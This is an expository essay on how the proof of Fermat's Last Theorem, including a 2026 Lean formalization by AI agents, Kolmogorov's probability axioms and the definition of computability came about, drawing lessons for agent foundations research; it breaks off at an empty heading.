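Wiles had to show that the counts for a semistable curve match the coefficients of some modular form. He planned to compare their remainders on division by 3, then by 9, by 27 and so on. Two whole numbers that leave the same remainder for every power of 3 are equal, so if the remainders matched at every stage, the counts would equal the coefficients. For most of the curves he cared about, a theorem by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell supplied the first stage. He had spent several months on powers of 2 before he noticed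 that powers of 3 would let him use that theorem.

Extending the match from one power to the next took years. In *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (1995), Wiles dates the turning point to the spring of 1991. He was comparing two algebraic structures, one describing every acceptable way to continue the match and the other describing only those that come from modular forms. He found that he could prove the two were the same by comparing two numbers calculated from them, which left him needing to bound the size of a certain group. In August 1991 he replaced his own method for doing this with a newer one by Matthias Flach. The last step came in May 1993, when a paper by Barry Mazur gave him the idea of using powers of 5 instead for the curves that the Langlands–Tunnell theorem missed.

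Wiles presented the proof in three lectures in Cambridge, England, from 21 to 23 June 1993. That autumn, questions from Nicholas Katz and Luc Illusie, who were reading the manuscript, led him to realize that his extension of Flach's method was incomplete.

Richard Taylor, a former student of Wiles, joined him in January 1994. They tried to repair the argument and failed, then spent the summer on a replacement using powers of 2, which also failed. In September Wiles took a last look at Flach's method to state exactly what was wrong with it. On 19 September he saw that he could make his abandoned approach of 1991 work by generalizing a result that Ehud de Shalit had explained to him at the Cambridge conference. He and Taylor checked the details over the next few days, and the proof appeared in two papers in May 1995.

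The concentration that came with working alone clearly helped Wiles, and this is often told as a story about the value of solitude. But for seven years nobody else could have noticed the error, which readers found within months of the announcement. Wiles was also not entirely alone, since in 1989 he had set his student Ravi Ramakrishna to work on theory that the proof needed, which took until 1991.

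### How long it took, and how many people

The proof came about 358 years after Fermat stated the theorem and about 40 years after the modularity conjecture. The final effort, from Ribet's theorem to the repair of Wiles's proof, took eight years.

Only the last of these figures describes somebody working on a proof that was within reach. Wiles told Raussen that he did not believe anyone in the nineteenth century could have solved the problem, at least not in this way, because too much mathematics was missing. For much of the twentieth century, hardly anyone was trying. In 1984 the problem had a record of three and a half centuries of failure, almost no active researchers and no promising idea, yet a proof was in print eleven years later. The lack of visible progress was a poor guide to how far away the solution was. This is only limited cause for optimism, because other problems that looked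 just as hopeless in 1984 stayed open for much longer.

The number of people involved also depends on how one counts. Two men finished the proof, but in the introduction to his paper Wiles credits ideas and results from more than twenty other mathematicians, most of whom were not trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Mazur, for example, developed the theory behind one of Wiles's two algebraic structures to understand a construction by Haruzo Hida. By this count, a large share of number theorists from the 1950s onwards contributed to the proof, although almost no one was openly working on Fermat's Last Theorem at the time.

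The few researchers in agent foundations might likewise be waiting for a tool that people in another field are already building. But Ribet's theorem made the borrowed tool useful for Fermat's Last Theorem by showing that one exact statement implies another. Nobody can prove that a result in another field settles the question of what a goal is until someone states that question exactly.

### The machine-checked proof of 2026

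In August 2026, AI agents wrote the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes the run day by day. A small team started it on 7 August, and dozens of copies of the company's AI model Claude finished it 11 days later. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to do next. Humans wrote no mathematics during the run except the one-line statement of the theorem.

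The finished proof contains about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and Shuze Chen built with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha, according to DAPLab (2026). Prove2Me keeps a tree of statements, and an agent proving one statement can rely on those below it even if they haven't been proved yet, so many agents can work at the same time. Agents also reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several that were false.

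The agents worked from a simplified version of Wiles's argument that Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor had published in 1995. Their task was to supply every step that human readers fill in for themselves, which took some ingenuity. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by Mazur. They finished it that evening, partly by finding an easier algebraic route when they got stuck on one approach. But they did not have to discover that elliptic curves were relevant, or how to get from powers of 3 to a full match.

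Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who compiled and checked the code, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from it, since he was already 99.9 percent sure the theorem was true. The speed impressed him. His own Lean project has £1 million and five years, and promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s. He also notes that the agents' main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards. An existing Lean proof of Kummer's theorem on regular primes covered the smaller ones.

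Lean would have rejected Wiles's 1993 proof, but repairing it would still have taken a new idea. The 11 days are best compared with the months that human readers spent checking Wiles's manuscript, because the agents started from a proof that took Wiles eight years to find.

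## The search for axioms of probability, 1654 to 1933

Fermat helped to found probability, and mathematicians got correct answers in it for nearly three centuries before they agreed on what sort of mathematical object a probability is. The unsolved problem was one of definition, unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, where everyone who worked on it knew what they had to prove.

### Dividing the stakes

Two players each put 32 coins into a pot, and the first to win three rounds will take all 64. Each has an even chance in every round. They have to stop when one player leads two rounds to one. How should they divide the pot?

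In 1494 Luca Pacioli divided such pots in proportion to the rounds won, which gives the leader about 43 coins. Under this rule, a player who had won the only round so far would take everything. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Fermat discussed this "problem of points" in letters and found a better answer by two methods.

Fermat imagined the players going on for two more rounds, which is always enough to settle the game. There are four equally likely results, and the leader loses only if the other player wins both rounds, so the leader should get three quarters of the pot, or 48 coins. Pascal looked one round ahead. If the leader wins it, he takes 64 coins. If he loses, the score is level and his fair share is 32. His fair share before the round is halfway between the two, which is 48. Pascal could then work back to earlier scores. A lead of two rounds to none, for example, is worth halfway between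 64 and 48, which is 56.

Both correct methods depend on knowing which cases are equally likely. Fermat's argument counts four results, but if the game stops when the leader wins the next round, there are only three. That first result is as likely as the other two together. A reader who treated all three as equally likely would wrongly give the leader two thirds, because he wins in two of them.

Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and Abraham de Moivre in 1718 defined the probability of an event as the number of equally likely cases in which it happens, divided by the total number of such cases. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) recounts that this definition lasted about 200 years, and that the rules for adding and multiplying probabilities followed from it by counting. Critics called it circular, since "equally likely" seems to mean "equally probable". It worked well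 for dice and cards, where people rarely disagreed about which cases were equally likely.

### Three answers to one question

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked a question that had several answers under the definition. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. A chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is then drawn at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

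One method is to choose the chord's two ends at random. We can turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its second end falls on the arc opposite the first end, so the probability is 1/3.

Another method is to choose a radius, pick a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at a right angle to the radius. Each side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, which has probability 1/2.

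One can also pick a random point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord with that point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls within a concentric circle of half the radius. This smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

There are infinitely many chords, so each method replaces counting with measuring, and each measures a different quantity (arcs, distances or areas). Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. In 1973 the physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to show that it had an answer by arguing that the result should not depend on the circle's size or position. This requirement gives 1/2 if one throws straws at the circle from far away. Alon Drory replied in 2015 that other physical procedures also meet this requirement and give 1/3 or 1/4.

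The classical theory had no way to state the missing information. It had no general account of which collections of chords have a probability, or of what makes an assignment of numbers to those collections acceptable. As late as 1912 Henri Poincaré wrote that "one can hardly give a satisfactory definition of probability".

### Hilbert's request and the missing tool

In 1900 David Hilbert, whose later programme for proof led to the definition of computability, presented 23 open problems to a congress in Paris. The sixth was to find axioms, like those of geometry, for the parts of physics that already relied on mathematics, starting with probability and mechanics. He mentioned Georg Bohlmann, who had called probability's addition and multiplication rules axioms instead of theorems in lectures on life insurance. Hilbert did not say what would count as success, and nobody could have checked a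 proposal the way they would check a proof.

The missing tool was measure theory, a general theory of length, area and volume. Émile Borel began it in the 1890s while studying infinite series, not probability. His main idea was to measure a set by covering it with an endless list of intervals, where earlier mathematicians had used only finitely many. For example, one can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and cover the first with an interval of length 1/20, the second with one of length 1/40, and so on, halving each time. The total length is 1/10, and starting with a smaller interval makes the total as small as one likes. The fractions therefore have length zero, although any finite set of intervals that covers them has total length at least 1. Henri Lebesgue built a new theory of integration on this idea in 1901.

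An endless series of coin tosses shows why this matters for probability. Every particular series has probability zero, so counting cases doesn't help. If we write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, each series becomes the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Lengths then match probabilities: "the first toss is heads" corresponds to the upper half of this range, which has length 1/2, and "heads, then tails" corresponds to a quarter of it. In 1909 Borel used this correspondence to state that the proportion of heads tends to 1/2 with probability 1. His proof had gaps, which Georg Faber and Felix Hausdorff filled by 1914.

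In 1915 Maurice Fréchet showed that the theory works for sets of any objects, including all the paths a moving particle might take, and not just for lines or surfaces. In 1930 Otton Nikodym extended another of Lebesgue's theorems to this general setting, and conditional probability later relied on his result.

Most of the mathematics was therefore available by 1915, eighteen years before Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms. Fréchet later said that all the elements had come together with Borel's work of 1909. Fréchet regarded probability as an application of mathematics rather than a branch of it, so he had not tried to supply axioms. The remaining delay came more from uncertainty about what the axioms should cover than from a missing theorem.

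The attempts in between support this. Rudolf Laemmel's dissertation of 1904 stated the multiplication rule only for independent events and never explained independence. Ugo Broggi, a student of Hilbert, wrongly claimed in 1907 that the addition rule for two events implies the rule for an infinite list of them. Hugo Steinhaus gave sound axioms in 1923, but only for tossing a coin. Evgeny Slutsky proposed the most radical change in 1922. He wanted to drop both "equally likely" and "probability", assign numbers to cases, and require that when a case splits into smaller ones, their numbers add up to the number of the original case. He called these numbers "valences" and treated probability as one use of them. Kolmogorov sketched a similar general theory in 1927, and he didn't call it probability either.

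### Kolmogorov's axioms

Kolmogorov took that step in 1933 in a 62-page book, *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* ("Foundations of the Theory of Probability"). He started with a set of possible outcomes and a collection of its subsets, which he called events. His six axioms are, in slightly modernized form:

1. If A and B are events, so are "A or B", "A and B" and "A but not B".
2. The set of all outcomes is an event.
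3. Every event A has a probability P(A), which is a number no smaller than 0.
4. The set of all outcomes has probability 1.
5. If A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
6. If each event in an endless list lies inside the one before it, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then their probabilities approach 0.

Given the other five, the sixth axiom is equivalent to the addition rule for an infinite list of events. It rules out choosing a positive whole number so that every number is equally likely. Each number would need probability zero, because otherwise the probabilities of enough numbers would add up to more than 1. "The number is greater than n" would then have probability 1 for every n, although no number is greater than every n. Kolmogorov admitted that he could hardly explain what the axiom means in experience, since people observe only finitely many events. He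 adopted it because it had proved useful.

Bertrand's three methods are now three different assignments of probabilities to the same set of chords. All three satisfy the axioms, so there is no contradiction, and "a random chord" is an incomplete description. The axioms don't determine which of the three to use.

The multiplication rule became a definition. If P(A) is above zero, the conditional probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Another of Bertrand's puzzles has three boxes with two drawers each. One box holds two gold medals, one holds two silver, and one holds a medal of each kind. Someone opens a random drawer of a random box and finds gold. The probability that it is the mixed box is then 1/3, because the probability of picking the mixed box and finding gold is 1/6, and the probability of finding gold is 1/2. Treating the two boxes that remain possible as equally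 likely would wrongly give 1/2.

The formula fails when A has probability zero, because one can't divide by zero. Suppose a point lands at random on a globe, with equal areas equally likely, and someone learns that it lies on the Greenwich meridian. The probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator depends on what kind of thin region the meridian stands for. If the information came from measuring longitude, the region is a slice that is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles. Half the slice's area lies within 30 degrees of the equator, so the probability is 1/2. If the region is instead a strip of constant width, the probability is 1/3, because 60 of the 180 degrees between the poles are within 30 degrees of the equator.

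Borel had explained in 1909 that the answer depends on how one makes the measurement. Kolmogorov built this into his definition of conditional probability, which requires one to specify a whole experiment, such as measuring longitude. Nikodym's theorem then gives conditional probabilities for all the experiment's possible results together. They are unique except on a set of results with total probability zero.

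Kolmogorov also showed when probabilities can be assigned to endless sequences of trials. For a fair coin, each particular sequence of n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ. These probabilities are consistent because, for example, the probability of "heads, tails" is 1/4, which is the sum of the probabilities of its two possible continuations, 1/8 each. Kolmogorov proved that whenever the probabilities for finitely many numerical measurements are consistent in this way, they determine probabilities for the endless sequence. Borel's claim about the proportion of heads then has an exact meaning, although no finite number of tosses could confirm or refute it. Percy Daniell had proved nearly the same theorem in 1919 without thinking about probability.

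### Rival accounts

Richard von Mises had offered a different foundation in 1919. He defined probability as the limiting proportion of an outcome in an endless random sequence, which he called a collective. A sequence counts as random only if each outcome has the same limiting proportion in every subsequence that one can select without knowing future outcomes. A sequence that alternates heads and tails fails this test, because choosing every second toss gives only heads or only tails.

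Abraham Wald proved in the 1930s that such sequences exist if one fixes a list of permitted selection rules. But in 1939 Jean Ville showed that for any such list, some sequence passes the test for every rule and has a limiting proportion of heads of 1/2, yet never has more tails than heads at any point. By Kolmogorov's axioms, a fair coin has about an 8 percent chance of never having more tails than heads in 100 tosses, a 0.8 percent chance in 10,000, and no chance of doing so forever. Von Mises had ruled out gambling systems that choose which tosses to bet on. Ville pointed out that gamblers can also vary how much they bet and on which side, and may be able to profit from a collective by doing so.

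The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti denied that probability exists in the world. He defined it as the price at which a person is willing to buy or sell a bet, and required only that no combination of bets can guarantee a loss. Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and someone prices a bet that pays $1 at 30 cents on A, 30 cents on B, and 70 cents on "A or B". An opponent buys the first two bets and sells the third. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and the opponent keeps 10 cents. To avoid such losses, prices must obey the addition rule for finitely many events. De Finetti saw no reason to extend the rule to infinitely many events, and he rejected the sixth axiom.

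In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox derived the rules of probability without bets or frequencies. He assumed that plausibility is a number, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. When three statements are combined, the result must be the same whether one starts with the first two or the last two. Cox showed that this forces the numbers, after a change of scale, to obey the multiplication rule. The argument needs further assumptions, such as that the combined plausibility varies smoothly and that there are enough statements to compare.

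Ville's objection to von Mises became the basis of game-theoretic probability, which Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk set out in a 2001 book. In this theory, an event has probability zero if some betting strategy never risks debt and would make a gambler infinitely rich if the event happened. If a supposedly fair coin keeps landing heads 60 percent of the time, a gambler who always stakes a tenth of her money on heads will have multiplied it by 4.5 after 100 tosses and by about 3.4 million after 1,000. Logical induction extends this sort of test to mathematical statements. Shafer and Vovk are also the two main historians of Kolmogorov's axioms, so they advocate a rival to the axioms whose history they wrote. But their judgement that Kolmogorov's book was mostly a synthesis agrees with what Fréchet said in 1937 and with the book's own preface.

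Kolmogorov gave his own view in two pages of his book, which people still argue about. He held that a probability is close to the frequency in a long series of trials, and that an event of very small probability will not happen on a single trial. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, examines Kolmogorov's remark that an event of probability zero may occur in a long enough series. He shows that this is compatible with the first five axioms, under which an event can have probability zero on every trial and still be certain to happen eventually. The sixth axiom, introduced later in the book, rules this out.

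The axioms succeeded despite these disputes because the competing accounts lead to almost the same calculations. Followers of de Finetti and von Mises would both give the leader 48 of the 64 coins. They disagree about the sixth axiom and about where probabilities come from, but most users of probability can ignore both questions. A definition of "goal" or "belief" might likewise be useful to researchers who disagree about what goals and beliefs are. But anyone who proposed axioms for probability could test them against more than two centuries of accepted answers, and agent foundations has far fewer accepted answers to test a definition against.

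### The time and people it took

Kolmogorov began writing on 26 October 1932, according to Vovk, and dated his preface Easter 1933, so the book took him less than six months. It took about six years counting from his 1927 sketch, which already contained most of the mathematics. The book came 279 years after Pascal and Fermat's letters and 33 years after Hilbert's request.

At least 25 people contributed to the search between 1900 and 1933. Shafer and Vovk name about 16 who proposed axioms or another foundation for probability, and about nine more who built the measure theory. The true number is higher, because they mostly leave out authors who seem not to have influenced Kolmogorov, such as John Maynard Keynes and Frank Ramsey, as they explain in a longer version of their history, *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2003). Few of these people made the foundations their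 main work. If each spent two years on them, which is only a guess, the total was about 50 person-years.

These dates end with publication, but acceptance took longer. The mathematician Mark Kac recalled that the book's abstractness frightened him away when he was a student in Lwów. Paul Lévy, a leading French probabilist, never used the axioms in his own research. Shafer and Vovk find that Kolmogorov's framework became dominant only after the Second World War. The framework also had gaps, especially for processes that change continuously in time, which the American mathematician Joseph Doob filled in a 1953 book. According to Snell's interview with Doob, the American Mathematical Society gave him a prize in 1984 for work "establishing probability as a branch of mathematics". If probability became a branch of mathematics only with Doob's work, the wait after Hilbert was at least 53 years.

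### Whether practice suffered

Most users of probability did well without axioms. Insurers used it to price policies, and in the 1870s Ludwig Boltzmann used it to explain why heat flows in one direction. British statisticians built much of their subject while taking little interest in foundations. Pure mathematicians also made progress. *The Heroic Age of Probability* lists some of their theorems, including Aleksandr Khinchin's 1924 law of the iterated logarithm, which gives the exact growth rate of the largest swings in a long series of coin tosses.

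Practitioners were slow to use the new theory. Harald Cramér adopted the axioms in his 1946 statistics textbook but had no use for their novel parts. William Feller was among Kolmogorov's earliest supporters, yet the first volume of his textbook (1950, according to Bingham's *Doob a halfcentury on*) deals only with outcomes that can be listed and so avoids measure theory.

This history counts against the general claim that people need exact definitions before they can build things that work, but it is weaker evidence about advanced AI. An insurer with a faulty theory would see the losses and raise its prices. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the theory should come first with AI because some mistakes could be too severe to learn from.

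The lack of axioms did slow work on infinite sequences and continuous change. In 1925 Khinchin and Kolmogorov had to translate a question about random sums into one about lengths on a line before they could answer it rigorously. Three years later Kolmogorov had to make up his own definition of the probability that such a sum converges, which involved taking three limits in succession. But a determined mathematician could still work around the lack of axioms. In 1923 Norbert Wiener used Daniell's theory of integration to show that a particle in Brownian motion, the random jiggling of a speck in a liquid, follows an unbroken path with probability 1 and has a definite speed at every moment with probability 0.

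## Hilbert's programme and the definition of computability, 1900 to 1936

In 1900, David Hilbert presented a list of problems. Besides axioms of probability, he asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction (the second problem) and a process that determines, in finitely many steps, whether an equation of a certain type has whole-number solutions (the tenth). He later widened both aims, seeking a proof that all of mathematics is free of contradictions and that every mathematical question can be settled, and a mechanical method for deciding whether one statement follows from others.

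Logicians showed in the 1930s that both of Hilbert's goals were unattainable. To prove that no mechanical method can decide whether any given statement is provable, they first had to define "mechanical method". The definition they found in 1936 is still in use, and MIRI's researchers cite this work as a precedent for their own.

### A contradiction in set theory

In the late nineteenth century Georg Cantor built a theory of infinite sets, and Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from pure logic. Frege's system let any property define a set, so "is a prime number" defines the set of primes. In 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a problem with the property "is a set that does not contain itself". The set of primes has this property, since a set isn't a prime number. Let R be the set of all sets that have it. If R contains itself, it lacks the property and so doesn't belong in R. If R doesn't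 contain itself, it has the property and so does belong in R.

One contradiction ruins a whole system, because any statement follows from it. Russell and Alfred North Whitehead rebuilt mathematics on a safer logic in *Principia Mathematica*, published in three volumes between 1910 and 1913. They gave every set a level and allowed it to contain only objects from the level below, so no set can contain itself. They needed more than 300 pages to reach the groundwork for 1 + 1 = 2. Their restrictions also blocked ordinary arguments about real numbers, so they added an "axiom of reducibility" to recover them. It states, roughly, that for every property with a complicated definition, some property with a simple definition applies to the same objects.

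Zach writes in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* that in 1917 Hilbert thought *Principia* had essentially solved the consistency problem. By about 1920 Hilbert had changed his mind, mainly because he could not accept the axiom of reducibility as a law of logic.

### Hilbert's programme

In 1921 Hilbert proposed a different approach in two steps. Mathematicians would first write their axioms and proofs in a formal language, so that a proof became a finite list of formulas that anyone could check by fixed rules, as the computer program Lean now does. They would then study these lists as mathematical objects and prove that none of them ends in a contradiction.

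The second step had to use only what Hilbert called finitary reasoning, which deals with finite strings of symbols and never treats an infinite collection as complete. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer and Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl objected to how mathematicians reasoned about infinite sets. Hilbert hoped to justify that reasoning with an argument even they would have to accept.

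Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, works through the simplest case of Hilbert's preferred method. Suppose someone has derived the false statement 0 ≠ 0, and the derivation refers to all the numbers at once only through a symbol e, which stands for "the smallest number whose square is more than 10, if there is one". One rule for e is that if any number has this property, then e has it. The method replaces e with 0 throughout. The ordinary axioms remain true, but a use of the rule might become "if 5² is more than 10, then 0² is more than 10", which is false.

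This failure shows that 5 has the property. Testing 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn shows that 4 is the smallest number that has it, and replacing e with 4 makes every use of the rule true. The derivation now starts from true statements about particular numbers, which can't lead to 0 ≠ 0, so the supposed derivation cannot exist.

Derivations can contain many of these symbols, some of them inside the definitions of others. Correcting the value of one can spoil the value of another, so someone had to prove that the corrections always end. Wilhelm Ackermann presented such a proof in his 1924 dissertation, but it contained an error. John von Neumann gave a correct proof the next year for a system without the axiom of induction. Ackermann then devised a new procedure, which he and Hilbert's assistant Paul Bernays believed worked for all of elementary arithmetic. In 1928 Hilbert told an international congress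 in Bologna that the consistency of arithmetic was established, and that the proof for the theory of real numbers lacked only one elementary theorem.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Kurt Gödel, a 24-year-old logician from Vienna, was trying to prove the consistency of the theory of real numbers when he found that Hilbert's aim could not be achieved. He announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930 and published it in 1931.

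Gödel began by coding statements as numbers. In a simplified version of his code, the symbol "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2. The formula "0 = 0" becomes the list 1, 2, 1, and its code is 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since a whole number splits into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the formula from 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a code by the same method. "The number m is the code of a proof of the formula with code n" is then a statement about whole numbers that one can check by calculation. *Principia* could therefore express statements about its own proofs as statements of arithmetic.

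The next step was to find a sentence about itself. Take a formula about an unspecified number x, such as "x is even", and replace x with the formula's own code. The result is a sentence about that code. Gödel applied this to a formula that means:

"If you take the formula with code x and replace its variable with x, the result has no proof."

This formula has a code too, which we can call d. Replacing x with d gives a sentence G:

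"If you take the formula with code d and replace its variable with d, the result has no proof."

But the formula with code d is the one Gödel started from, and replacing its variable with d gives G. So G is true if and only if G has no proof.

If *Principia* contained a proof of G, it would also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is a calculation and *Principia* can reproduce any such calculation. But that is the opposite of G, so *Principia* would be inconsistent. If *Principia* is consistent, G therefore has no proof, which means G is true. *Principia* can't prove the opposite of G either, as long as it proves no false statements about whole numbers, so it leaves G undecided.

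If we add G as a new axiom, the same construction produces an undecided sentence for the enlarged system. This holds however many axioms we add, provided there is a mechanical way to recognize them, so more people working on *Principia* could never have completed it.

The second incompleteness theorem is that *Principia*, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. The argument that consistency makes G unprovable is elementary enough to write out in *Principia*. Since "G has no proof" amounts to G, *Principia* proves "if *Principia* is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent *Principia* cannot do. Von Neumann, who was in the audience at Königsberg, worked out the theorem shortly afterwards and wrote to Gödel, who had already found it.

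Löb's theorem is a later generalization of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is the special case for the sentence 0 = 1. In agent foundations, Löb's theorem is the obstacle to an agent trusting its successor.

### What remained of Hilbert's aim

Logicians believed they could formalize all the finitary reasoning in the existing consistency proofs within *Principia*. If such reasoning could prove *Principia* consistent, *Principia* would contain a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel had ruled out. Von Neumann soon found an example on which Ackermann's procedure failed.

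One way to avoid this conclusion was to find a finitary argument that did not fit inside *Principia*. *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* (2021) points out that Hilbert could hope for one because he never fully defined "finitary". In 1934 he still denied that Gödel's results had made his programme hopeless. Two years later Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent, using one principle that goes beyond the usual axioms of arithmetic.

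Gentzen gave every derivation a measure of complexity and showed that each step in simplifying the derivation lowers the measure. His measures are ordered somewhat like pairs of numbers in dictionary order. The pair (2, 0) can fall to (1, 1,000,000), and the second number can then fall at most a million times before the first has to fall again. Every such descent ends, although no limit on its length can be stated in advance. Gentzen's ordering is far longer, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that every descent in it ends. People who doubt arithmetic may also doubt that these descents all end, so his proof does not give them the reassurance that Hilbert had promised.

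Hilbert's aim was precise enough for Gödel to refute it, although the meaning of "finitary" was somewhat vague. The programme also had many researchers by the standards of logic, with Bernays, Ackermann, Heinrich Behmann, Moses Schönfinkel and von Neumann all working with Hilbert in Göttingen at some point in the 1920s. It still failed, because what they were looking for did not exist.

The apparent progress of Hilbert's group did not show whether its goal was achievable. Hilbert thought his consistency proof was nearly finished two years before Gödel announced his incompleteness result, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem looked hopeless eleven years before a proof was published. A research programme can steadily produce partial results even if its goal is impossible.

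The partial results were still useful. Hilbert's group separated the basic logic of "all" and "some" from larger systems such as Frege's and *Principia*, and turned proofs into objects that mathematicians could study. Gödel's theorems and the next question both depended on this work.

### The decision problem

In their 1928 textbook, Hilbert and Ackermann asked for a procedure that decides, in finitely many operations, whether a given logical formula is universally valid. A formula is universally valid if it is true whatever its symbols refer to. For example, "everything either has property F or lacks it" is universally valid, but "something has property F" is not, because F might be a property that nothing has. They called finding such a procedure "the main problem of mathematical logic". Logicians often call the problem by its German name, the *Entscheidungsproblem*.

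A solution would have been useful well beyond logic. Mathematicians could have found out whether a conjecture follows from a finite list of axioms just by testing the formula "if the axioms are true, then so is the conjecture". They could also have checked whether the axioms contradict each other. In 1921 Behmann compared such a method to the philosophers' stone and imagined handing over the proof of theorems to "mathematical laborers".

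Special cases encouraged this hope. Formulas made only from "and", "or", "not" and "if" can be checked with a table of every combination of true and false. In 1915 Leopold Löwenheim had found a method for formulas about properties of single objects. If a formula mentions two properties, there are only four kinds of object (those with both, only the first, only the second, or neither). Objects of the same kind are interchangeable, so it is enough to check every possible world with up to four objects.

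Formulas about relations between objects are harder, because checking finite worlds is not enough. For example, three statements are all true of the whole numbers, but no finite world can satisfy them together: nothing is below itself; everything is below something; and if a is below b and b is below c, then a is below c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* lists methods that Ackermann, Bernays, Schönfinkel, Gödel, Frank Ramsey and others found for restricted classes of formula.

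Some mathematicians suspected that there was no general method. G. H. Hardy told an audience in Cambridge in 1928 that he did not expect one, and that this was fortunate because mathematicians would otherwise have nothing left to do. Von Neumann had written much the same a year earlier, but admitted that no one knew how to prove it.

Only a negative answer required an exact definition of a method. Anyone who found a method could have written it down, and other people would have recognized it as mechanical without a definition. But to prove that no method exists, one has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

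### Definitions from Princeton

The primitive recursive functions, an obvious candidate for a definition of computability, had already proved too narrow. They are built up step by step, as addition is from repeated counting, multiplication from repeated addition, and powers from repeated multiplication, and they include almost every function in ordinary arithmetic. But one can also define a function that moves to the next operation each time its input grows by 1. Its first values are 1 + 1 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4 and 3³ = 27, and the fourth is already far too long to write out. In 1928 Ackermann published a function of this type and proved that it grows too fast to be primitive recursive, even though a person with enough time and paper could calculate any of its values by following rules.

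At Princeton, Alonzo Church and his students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser developed the lambda calculus, a notation in which all calculation is substitution. It represents the number 2 as the instruction "do it twice" and 3 as "do it three times". Addition means following one instruction and then the other, so doing something twice and then three times gives 2 + 3 = 5. Multiplication means repeating a repetition, so doing something three times, and doing all of that twice, gives 2 × 3 = 6. A function is lambda-definable if repeated substitution produces its values. Church proposed in about 1934 that these are exactly the functions a person can calculate by a mechanical method.

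Gödel, who was lecturing at Princeton that year, called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter from Church to Kleene. He suggested starting instead from axioms that state the generally accepted properties of calculation. In his lectures he defined the "general recursive" functions, whose values follow from a list of equations by simple substitutions, but he wasn't convinced that these included every calculable function either.

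Church and Kleene then proved that the general recursive functions and the lambda-definable functions are the same. When Church published his thesis in 1936, he stated it mainly in terms of recursive functions, probably because of Gödel's doubts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church*.

Church also argued that any calculation is a series of steps in some system of logic, and that if each step is recursive, the whole calculation is too. But he gave no good reason why each step had to be recursive. Someone who doubted that mechanical methods compute only recursive functions could have the same doubt about a single step.

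### Turing's clerk

Alan Turing was 22 when he heard about the decision problem in Max Newman's lectures at Cambridge in 1935. Newman recalled telling the class that a constructive process is purely mechanical, and thought he might also have said that a machine could carry it out. Turing then tried to work out what kind of machine that would be.

In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations, and Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, asked what such a clerk can do. She works with symbols on squared paper. She can use only finitely many different symbols, because with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. She can take in only a limited number at a glance, so she has to compare 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 digit by digit to tell whether they are the same number. She can shift her attention by no more than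 a fixed distance at a time. What she does next depends only on the symbols in view and her state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter.

Turing argued that written notes could replace the clerk's states of mind, which might seem to be something no machine has. The clerk could stop after every step, write a note explaining how to continue, and forget everything else. The note and the symbols on the paper would then determine the rest of the calculation.

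A machine can do the same work with a paper tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square, and a finite table determines what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving a blank square after each digit for rough work. He also designed a universal machine that can imitate any other machine whose description is written on its tape.

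Gödel accepted Turing's definition and later called it correct "beyond any doubt". Church had offered a notation and observed that it covered the known cases, whereas Turing started from the limits on anyone who calculates by rule and showed that his machines can do everything within those limits. Anyone who rejects the definition therefore has to say which of the limits is wrong. Gödel later objected that a mind keeps developing and so may have no fixed, finite set of states, but that objection concerns what people can discover over time, and the definition covers only calculation by fixed rules.

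Emil Post in New York reached almost the same definition independently and submitted it in October 1936, about five months after Turing. In his version, a worker moves along an endless row of boxes, one at a time, and can mark a box, erase the mark, or check whether the box is marked. *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky* (2020) quotes Post as expecting his version to prove equivalent to Church's. He criticized Church for presenting a working hypothesis, which needed "continual verification", as a definition.

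### Why the agreement mattered

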